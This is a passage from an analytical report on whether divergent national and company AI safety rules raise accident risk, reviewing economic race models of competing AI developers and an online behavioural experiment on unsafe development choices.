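# Separate national and company approaches to AI safety, accident risk, and the case for common standards

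## The argument from separate safety rules to accidents

Countries write their own rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and the companies that build AI systems add their own policies. These rules and policies cover how developers test a system, how they contain it during testing, and when they may release it to the public. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of international AI protocols, contrasts the European Union (EU), which imposes controls before a system reaches the market, with the United States, which relies more on voluntary measures, although developers in both places use largely similar designs and data. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that these frameworks differ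 in the risks they cover, how they define the thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one.

One argument in AI governance, the study of how societies should steer AI, is that accidents are more likely when countries and companies follow different safety rules. Developers then have reasons to do less about safety, and people learn of dangers later than they could. According to this argument, both problems would shrink if everyone used the same tests and procedures.

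### Accidents and incidents

An accident here means unintended harm from an AI system, as opposed to misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm on purpose. The typical accident in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) sorts the technical causes into three groups. A system may malfunction on inputs unlike its training data, as a skin-cancer app might if its makers trained it mainly on images of pale skin. It may pursue the goal its designers specified when they meant something slightly different. Or its operators may be unable to monitor it or to stop it in time.

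Someone can be to blame for an accident. In the online discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant objected that harm caused by negligence is not an accident. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah's broader usage fits better here because the argument is largely about negligence, such as when a developer tests too little and causes harm it did not want.

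An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, limits incidents to events that caused actual harm and calls events that could have led to harm hazards. The OECD definition also covers harm from the use of a system as well as from its malfunction, so a count of OECD incidents includes both accidents and misuse.

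### Standards and how they gain force

HZN, the Croatian standards institute, defines a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. This report uses a slightly looser definition, in which a common standard is any written requirement, process or test method that several developers or countries adopt.

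Standards can cover products, processes or tests, which HZN's *Types of standards* lists separately. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. One for AI might require every agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software) to stop and hand over to a person when it loses contact with its monitor. A process standard sets requirements for how people work. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) proposes one under which researchers would complete a checklist before starting a project, giving a precise specification of the system, the measures they have taken to make it robust, and their methods of assurance. A measurement standard sets out how testers arrive at a result. For AI, that means a shared test protocol that specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring. Cihon also proposed a measurement standard, so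 that people could assess the capabilities of AI systems consistently across the world.

Most standards are voluntary, and a developer that ignores one breaks no law. They gain force from other institutions:

- **Law.** National regulations can cite a standard and require compliance with it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the standards under the EU's main AI law as having quasi-legal standing. World Trade Organization rules also oblige members to use international product standards where suitable ones exist, though Cihon notes that few disputes under those rules have ended in success.
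- **Procurement.** Managers at the US Department of Defense can cite a standard in a request for bids, write it into the contract and then use it to judge the contractor's work.
- **Private contracts.** A multinational company can demand the same of its suppliers.
- **Liability.** A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence against the state's attorney general if they substantially comply with a risk-management profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or with another recognised framework, as DLA Piper (2025) reported. Compliance can also lower insurance premiums.

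### Cihon's 2019 report

Cihon, then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out an early full version of the argument. Governments use national AI strategies to attract research and industry, and Cihon feared that these strategies would produce fractured governance and, in the long run, a race to the bottom in which countries speed up AI development without a matching increase in oversight. This can happen even if no developers move abroad, because a government may weaken its rules for fear that they will leave.

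Cihon argued that international standards would help by spreading good practice and building trust. Many laboratories with advanced ambitions had no focus on safety, and even a tentative list of best practices would improve on that. A laboratory that publicly commits to a specific standard builds trust by giving its rivals partial information about how it works, without opening its research to them. Cihon also counted cheaper development as a benefit. But cheaper deployment draws in more money and could encourage racing, meaning that developers build or release faster than they would jointly choose because each fears losing to a rival. Cihon replied that safety standards and greater trust would counteract this.

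Whether companies follow a standard without enforcement depends on who gains from it. A phone that can call every other phone is worth more to its owner, so manufacturers keep to a shared calling protocol without any policing. Cihon calls this a network standard. With pollution standards, the company that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts, and everyone else benefits. Each company then does best if the others comply and it does not, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Such a standard needs enforcement, for instance through a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product or process meets the standard. AI safety standards will often need enforcement for the same reason.

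Cihon conceded that the market rewards meeting a standard less the further an activity is from a sale. Basic research is very far from one, so there is no customer to ask for a certificate. Cihon concluded that safety standards for basic research were unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers and outside groups. This gap matters because a system can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In a shorter piece later that year, in the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series, Cihon added that trade disputes could politicise the standards bodies themselves.

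A footnote in the original report also weakens the fear of a race to the bottom. In it, Cihon acknowledged that researchers seldom observe such races, because policy and corporate investment both change slowly. Cihon thought AI might be different given the stakes, but this was conjecture, and the report gave no example of a government that had cut AI safety rules to keep a developer from leaving.

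### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Countries and developers differ in how they test, contain and release similar AI systems.
2. These differences reduce the effort that developers put into safety, or they hide hazards.
3. Less effort and more hidden hazards lead to more accidents.
4. Common standards would reverse this at an acceptable cost.

Someone can accept the first premise and reject the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that evidence for one step in a causal chain like this does not automatically support the whole chain.

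The third premise assumes that safety effort works, so it is not quite a truism. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well current AI risk management performs in practice, and they describe tests before release as a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. If a test catches little, dropping it reduces safety only slightly.

The fourth premise contains two claims, one about the effects of common standards and one about their drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can mean long negotiations. *Position*, which favors standards, warns that they may also entrench large firms and shut out small ones.

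Defenders can answer part of this with a narrower proposal, in which countries could keep different AI laws but share technical standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) compares AI standards to those for shipping containers, which let goods cross borders even though countries have different speed limits and drive on different sides of the road. The comparison shows that common standards can coexist with different laws. But container dimensions are one of Cihon's examples of a network standard, and shippers follow them because doing so is profitable. The comparison therefore gives little reason to expect companies to follow a standard that costs them money.

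### Four pathways from different rules to less safety

The second premise combines four mechanisms: competitive pressure, movement to jurisdictions with lax rules, test results that nobody can compare, and lessons that do not spread between countries and companies. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them.

A company builds an agent that orders medicines for hospitals but doubles a dose in 5% of long orders. Country A requires 50 trial runs on long orders before release, and Country B requires one. If the runs are independent, Country A's test has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of exposing the fault, while Country B's has a 5% chance.

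Competitive pressure works through the fear of losing customers. The company had planned to do 50 runs everywhere, but a rival is already selling to hospitals in Country B after one run, so the company drops the other 49 there. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off for real developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing, and for governments that believe other countries lack comparable safety measures. The best-known AI case is probably Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering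 cutting the project. The case is good evidence that pressure can lead a company to disable a safety measure, but it didn't involve a conflict between two countries' rules, and some of the pressure came from inside the company.

Regulatory arbitrage, or movement to lax jurisdictions, does require a difference in rules. If the company threatens to move its offices to Country B, and Country A responds by cutting its requirement from 50 runs to five, the chance of exposing the fault falls from 92% to about 23%. The threat's credibility depends on what triggers the rule. The Texas law, as defined in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* chapter, covers anyone who develops a system offered in the state, so a developer that keeps its Texan customers can't escape the law by moving its offices. Rules on how a laboratory contains a model before release are easier to escape,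 because they usually bind only laboratories located in the jurisdiction.

People draw opposite conclusions from the danger that developers will relocate in response to safety rules. Cihon treats it as a reason for international standards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, using the same danger to warn against regulation, and disputes that warning. If developers rarely relocate for this reason, both arguments lose most of their strength.

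The third mechanism can cause accidents even without competition. Country A's testers find the fault in three of their 50 runs and publish a success rate of 94%. Country B's testers do one run, which goes well, and publish 100%. A hospital manager who compares the two figures will trust the weaker test more. In 2021 Arnold and Toner wrote that there was no standard way to test real-world AI systems for accident risk. The problem still affects safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that others find this evidence hard to verify or reproduce because testers follow no common method.

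Separate rules can also keep lessons learned in one country from reaching another. A pharmacist in Country B notices a doubled dose and corrects it before anyone takes it. Country B collects reports only of actual harm, so the pharmacist tells no one. Country A's 50 runs had an 8% chance of missing the fault, and if they did miss it, hospitals there have to discover it themselves. Arnold and Toner recommended a shared collection of reports on accidents and near misses, with the US aviation database as one model, and legal protection for commercial secrets so that companies would contribute. Common definitions matter too, and the OECD developed its own so that regulators in different countries could work from the same reference points.

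The same case also gives reasons to doubt the argument. Once Country A's testers have found the fault, the company may well repair the agent for all its customers, since one version is cheaper to maintain than two. Country A's stricter rule would then protect patients in Country B. And if the two countries agreed to use Country B's single run as a common test, both would miss the fault 95% of the time. So the fourth premise holds only if the common standards are also demanding enough.

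### Divergent rules and market fragmentation

Divergent rules are differences in safety rules or practices between countries or companies. Market fragmentation is the division of an industry among many competing developers. The two are easy to confuse because writers on AI call both "fragmentation". *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* uses the word for differences between national authorities, whereas an economist who calls an industry fragmented usually means it has many small firms.

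A fragmented market and divergent rules can occur separately. Fifty developers under one law form a fragmented market and can race each other even though the rules are uniform. A single developer that sells in two countries with different laws has no competitor, but the divergent rules can still produce test results that nobody can compare.

Much of the available evidence concerns competition alone. Economic models of AI races mostly examine what rivals gain by cutting safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind an opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes competition between developers or states as a separate risk. Such findings support the competitive-pressure mechanism but provide little evidence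 on whether differences in rules make that pressure worse.

This distinction affects what each remedy can be expected to achieve. If every country already had the same weak rules, developers could still race, and harmonisation would do nothing because there would be no differences left to remove. A binding minimum would help by making the rules stricter. Reducing the number of developers is a different remedy, and it carries its own risk because a single fault in a model that many hospitals and banks rely on can affect all of them at once.

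### Evidence that would test each premise

The premise that practices differ is the easiest to check. Researchers can compare laws and safety frameworks clause by clause. They also need to look at what companies do, because the tests companies run may be more or less alike than their documents.

The best evidence on whether differences between countries' rules reduce safety effort or hide hazards would come from cases in which the rules changed while the number of competitors stayed the same. Researchers could check whether developers tested less after their country loosened its rules, and whether other governments then loosened theirs. Records of where companies moved their laboratories, and why, would help show whether differences in rules lead companies to relocate. To see whether incomparable tests conceal hazards, researchers could run one model through two countries' protocols and check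 whether the results lead to different decisions about release. If a failure already recorded in one country later recurred in another, that would suggest the second country had not learned from the first.

Showing that separate safety rules lead to accidents requires accident rates, such as accidents per hour of use. Raw counts are misleading because a country that strictly requires reporting will record more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its systems are safer. Bengio and colleagues name the lack of incident reporting as an obstacle to judging whether current practices reduce risk.

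The most direct evidence available on the effect of common standards is the accident record of other industries before and after they adopted them. A fall in accidents proves little without a comparison group, because careful companies may be the first to sign up. Researchers need to measure the drawbacks separately, including compliance costs, delayed releases and the regulatory experiments that countries gave up.

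## What economic models predict about competing developers

Economists have studied competitive pressure mainly through game theory. In their models, each developer chooses how much care to take or how fast to work. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The models are useful for checking whether common assumptions about AI competition imply less safety, and which of those assumptions matter most, but they are not evidence about how companies behave.

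### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

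If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en. With e and μ both at 1, that probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity e lowers these figures to 0% and 60%. In this model, teams reduce safety because they care who wins and reducing it improves their chance of winning.

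More information about capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its capability lead over the runner-up divided by e, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to cut its own safety to overtake. A narrower lead therefore means less safety and a higher risk of disaster.

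Both effects have exceptions. If enmity is mild and capability matters little (e and μ both 0.5), the probability of disaster with two teams is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Adding teams can also lower the risk. With private capabilities, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

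### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as engineers and computers, between safety and speed, which improves its chance of arriving first. In the model, when the same industry-wide resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

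In the model, reaching AGI also has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, she said, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why some heads of AI companies spend billions on the technology while warning about it and asking for regulation. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to give up safety.

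The policy implications are less obvious. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources can improve safety, so limiting computing power could make such a market less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convince the others that it will go slower and spend more on safety, they slow down too. This gives some support to Cihon's hope that a public commitment to a standard would build trust, provided that rivals can verify the commitment.

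### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the gap between the speed a racing developer chooses and the speed the industry would choose for itself. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and the developer chooses the share for capability research.

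In Gan's model, the hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore lets each stage arrive with more safety knowledge, but it also means people spend longer living with a dangerous system. Gan adds up the hazard to get a cumulative hazard H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H). A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

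Now suppose that one more month of delay by the whole industry would cut H by some amount. A racing developer accepts the month only if that cut is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later payoffs. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of the industry's final value, and κ measures how strongly arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning that prize. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. At that value of κ, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

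In the formula, a developer that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% because it waits less for its payoff, and another κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5%, because its chance of the prize goes up, for a total of 2.75%. But when only one of three developers delays, the hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three do. So the industry-wide value of a month's delay has to reach three times 2.75%, about 8.3%, before any developer will accept it. Under a common rule on research shares, all three arrive together and nobody's odds change. Each developer then loses only the 0.25% by delaying a month, and the industry keeps slowing down until a further month is worth no more than that.

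These are Gan's main results for three developers:

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One holds back, two respond freely | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All three race, with safety shares raised to 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
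| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff lasts 18 months when all three race and 69 months under the unlimited common rule. That rule comes close to halting research, which reflects the model's assumptions. Developers earn nothing from customers along the way and discount the future at only 3% a year, so they lose little by waiting. The model also leaves out the public's gains from better AI. The row with a 12-month limit, which leaves a 47% risk, is probably a better guide to what a politically possible rule would do.

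The 75% figure is also an input rather than a finding. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the inputs as illustrative. Gan also chose κ so that racing developers would put half their compute into research. Gan therefore assumes that developers race this hard and calculates how large the prize effect must be to explain it.

With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the same exercise gives a much smaller gap. The racing developer's threshold falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's instead of 33 times, and the common rule reduces the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Developers in the model race because of the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. How much of the gap each cause accounts for depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65%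 of the gap at the higher risk level and 44% at the lower one. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, developers would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates below that level, at 5 to 10%, though for catastrophe in general and not for a full-speed takeoff.

More developers make the race riskier in Gan's model too. The probability is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. Gan gives each added developer its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide up a fixed pool. The result partly reflects an assumption that each developer's share of the hazard shrinks as others join. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still increases in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

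### Safety effort and speed

Most proposals for common AI standards call for greater safety effort, such as more testing, better containment and outside audits. In Gan's model, a limit on speed has very different effects from these measures.

When every developer has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers put all their remaining compute into capability research. The risk still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. Developers also speed up if a standard makes safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

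Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race. That is true in the model, but the fall of 21 percentage points is still large, and close to what the common rule achieves with a year of delay. The fall assumes compliance, however. Gan imposes the 25% share on every developer and does not ask whether a voluntary standard would get them to spend that much.

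A standard for safety effort can also limit speed indirectly, if it forbids a developer to continue until it meets a safety requirement. The AI Futures Project's example includes such a regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judged that this would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan uses that judgment to set the model's parameters, so the model can't confirm it.

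### When rivals can respond to each other

Each developer in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps to it. A pledge to go slowly fails there because each developer would gain by breaking it and the others could not respond. Real companies watch each other and adjust, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this.

In this model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with its distance from the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with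 its rival's, where α is larger than β. Restraint means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risks. They compare it with two cutoffs:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Racing together pays better than restraint even after allowing for the danger.
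- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α**, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. A leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower levels of danger.

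The middle range is the most relevant to standards because both firms are better off with restraint there, but neither can get it by slowing down alone. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. It would slow down if it expected the rival to hold back as well once they were level.

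Section 1 described the problem that safety standards have to solve as a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, however, a company that expects restraint from its rival also prefers restraint, because abandoning it would start a race. A common standard could then work partly by helping each company predict what the other will do, much as a calling protocol does for phone makers. But this requires each company to find out quickly when the other has abandoned restraint.

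### Hidden capabilities

Companies often use unreleased models internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when a rival can see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices. Its rival may then start racing too, but the lead remains.

Whatever the lag, restraint fails at low levels of danger and survives at high levels. At intermediate levels, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 as before, a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the formula gives a longest workable lag of about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. The units mean little outside the model, but the general result is that a developer gains more by cheating when it can hide its progress for longer.

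A standard could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside a company and track its unreleased models, and they name METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, as a possible example. A shared test protocol also seems useful, because the firms in their model see each other's capabilities perfectly once the lag is over, while real companies publish scores from different tests. If a rival can't tell whether a higher score reflects a stronger model or an easier test, it also can't tell whether anyone has broken the agreement.

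Armstrong and colleagues found that public information about capabilities usually raises the risk, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once and the race then ends. A leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to cut safety, and the rival has no later chance to punish or reward that choice. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can respond to each other, which seems more realistic when firms release model after model. Still, the earlier result is a reason to be careful about what a standard reveals. If companies think that one of them is about to win decisively, publishing the exact gap between them could make the end of the race more dangerous.

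Two companies that can see each other perfectly may still race, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. In the model, a capability also poses no danger until its developer deploys it. This leaves out systems that do damage during testing, which a standard for internal models would be meant to catch.

### Similar systems and early release

A common standard may make developers' systems more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this. In its model, two firms each have a system that is unsafe with probability λ, and each firm can release its system now or test it first and release it later. A firm earns 1 from a safe system when it has the market to itself and pays L in liability for an unsafe one. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other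 firm enters. The parameter ρ measures how strongly the safety of the two systems is correlated, from 0 for independent risks to 1 for identical ones.

Take the case in which tests catch every fault. If an early release loses money on average, the firms' joint profit is highest when both wait for their test results. But a firm that releases early also gains a lasting advantage in market share, worth

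δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½),

where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. If this exceeds the expected loss from an early release, both firms release untested systems. If it lies between half the loss and the full loss, each firm releases early only when it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

The gain grows with ρ because when one firm's system is safe, a similar rival system is probably safe too. The firm can therefore expect a competitor later and has more reason to take customers now. If λ = 0.55, L = 1, δ = 1 and k = 0.8, an early release loses 0.10 on average. With independent risks, the gain is 0.06, and the firms can still coordinate on waiting. With identical risks, it is 0.135, and each firm releases early whatever the other does.

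The size of this effect depends heavily on how often systems are unsafe. Going from independent to identical risks multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the probability that a system is unsafe. That more than doubles the gain in the example, but if only one system in ten is unsafe, the gain grows by just 11%. For common AI products with rare serious faults, similarity may therefore not add much to the pressure to release early, though it would still create the separate problem of both products failing together.

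What a standard makes similar also matters. Choi and colleagues have in mind systems that share methods and underlying models. Prescribing a design would add to that kind of similarity, but prescribing a test need not. Two companies using the same test could still miss the same fault. The model can't show how serious that would be, because in it each firm's test succeeds or fails independently of the other's. It does show that a good test is not enough, since the firms in the example have a perfect one and skip it. A common test protocol would prevent this only if a rule made companies wait for the result before release.

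Competition can also cause too much delay. When tests are weak and the two systems are alike, a firm can learn whether its own system is safe by letting its rival release first. Each firm may then wait for the other, even when an early release would raise their joint profit. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. When potential harms are very large, waiting is usually better for society anyway, so this problem matters more for ordinary products than for catastrophic risks.

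Their remedies include higher liability, smaller first-mover advantages and more variety among systems. Where these aren't available, they see a case for direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

### Publishing everything

A race can also disappear without any limit on speed. In one version of Gan's model, every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings, so they all work from the same frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so research no longer improves anyone's odds of winning the prize. Each developer's research also changes the whole industry's hazard and arrival date in the same proportion, and the developer weighs the two against each other as a common rule would. The three developers slow to the common-rule speed, using an average of 0.06% of compute for capability research.

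This seems to conflict with the warning about similar systems, since developers who share all their findings will probably build similar systems. The formula from Choi and colleagues resolves most of the conflict because it multiplies the effect of similarity by k − ½, the advantage of going first. If publication is complete and immediate, that advantage is close to zero and similarity no longer encourages early release. But developers who publish with a delay, or keep their best findings private, could end up with more similar systems and still have a head start worth racing for.

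Gan accepts that real releases fall short of the ideal in these ways, and adds that published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the risk that people who want to do harm could use the findings. A full assessment would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of a slower race.

A company can let outsiders monitor it without publishing its findings. An evaluator can report how capable a model is, or how much compute goes to safety, without revealing how the company built the model. Such reports make restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they do not change the reward for arriving first in Gan's.

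### Ordinary accidents and national rules

All five models are about catastrophe, and in most of them a disaster at one company ruins every company, which gives each a selfish reason for caution. If the hospital agent doubles a dose, however, its maker may lose customers and pay damages while its rivals gain. That could make a developer more or less careful than the models predict, depending on how well buyers and courts can detect the fault. Choi and colleagues come closest to modelling this situation, because their firms pay liability and can withdraw an unsafe product, but they too describe the harm as catastrophic.

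None of the models contains two countries with different rules, which is the larger gap for the argument about divergent rules. The models vary the number of competitors, the prize, the information or the similarity of the systems. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but applying them this way would mean treating each country as a single player with no domestic rules.

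Gan's case in which one developer holds back alone is the closest to a difference in rules. It could be read as a strict country with one developer and a lax country with two. The risk is 57% in this case, compared with 75% if nobody has a strict rule and 6% if the strict rule covers everyone. The strict country therefore achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

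That result depends on how the lax country's developers respond. Gan finds that when one developer shows slightly more restraint, the others slow down if the prize is large relative to the rest of their business and speed up if it is small. The baseline numbers fall exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

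## A behavioural experiment and an expert survey on competition and safety

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment on how people respond when a rival takes risks or holds back. The experiment builds on the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers who skip safety precautions move faster but may suffer a setback.

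### The game

The researchers recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

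Unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Only winners and tied players faced this risk, and losers kept their round earnings however often they chose Unsafe.

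These rules make a single Unsafe choice very tempting. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, they win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player's setback risk is only 10% and their expected payoff is about 99 points. The main reason not to do it is that the rival may then choose Unsafe too.

### The null results

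Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. They measured that attitude by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

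The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Participants in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). The risk level may not be the cause, though, because the three groups played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between groups is no longer significant.

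The paper also contains an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the main setting, the model predicts 99% Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Unsafe play among human participants did not fall nearly as sharply. Fernández Domingos and Han get a closer fit by assuming much noisier behaviour, but a fit obtained by adjusting the model to the data is weak support for the theory behind it.

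### What predicted unsafe choices

After these null results, the researchers looked for other patterns. Their regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The coefficients are in log-odds, so a coefficient b multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by e^b. These are the main ones from the fullest model:

| Predictor | Coefficient | p-value | Odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
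| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.002 | 1.8 times as high |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 26% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 | 1.2 times as high |

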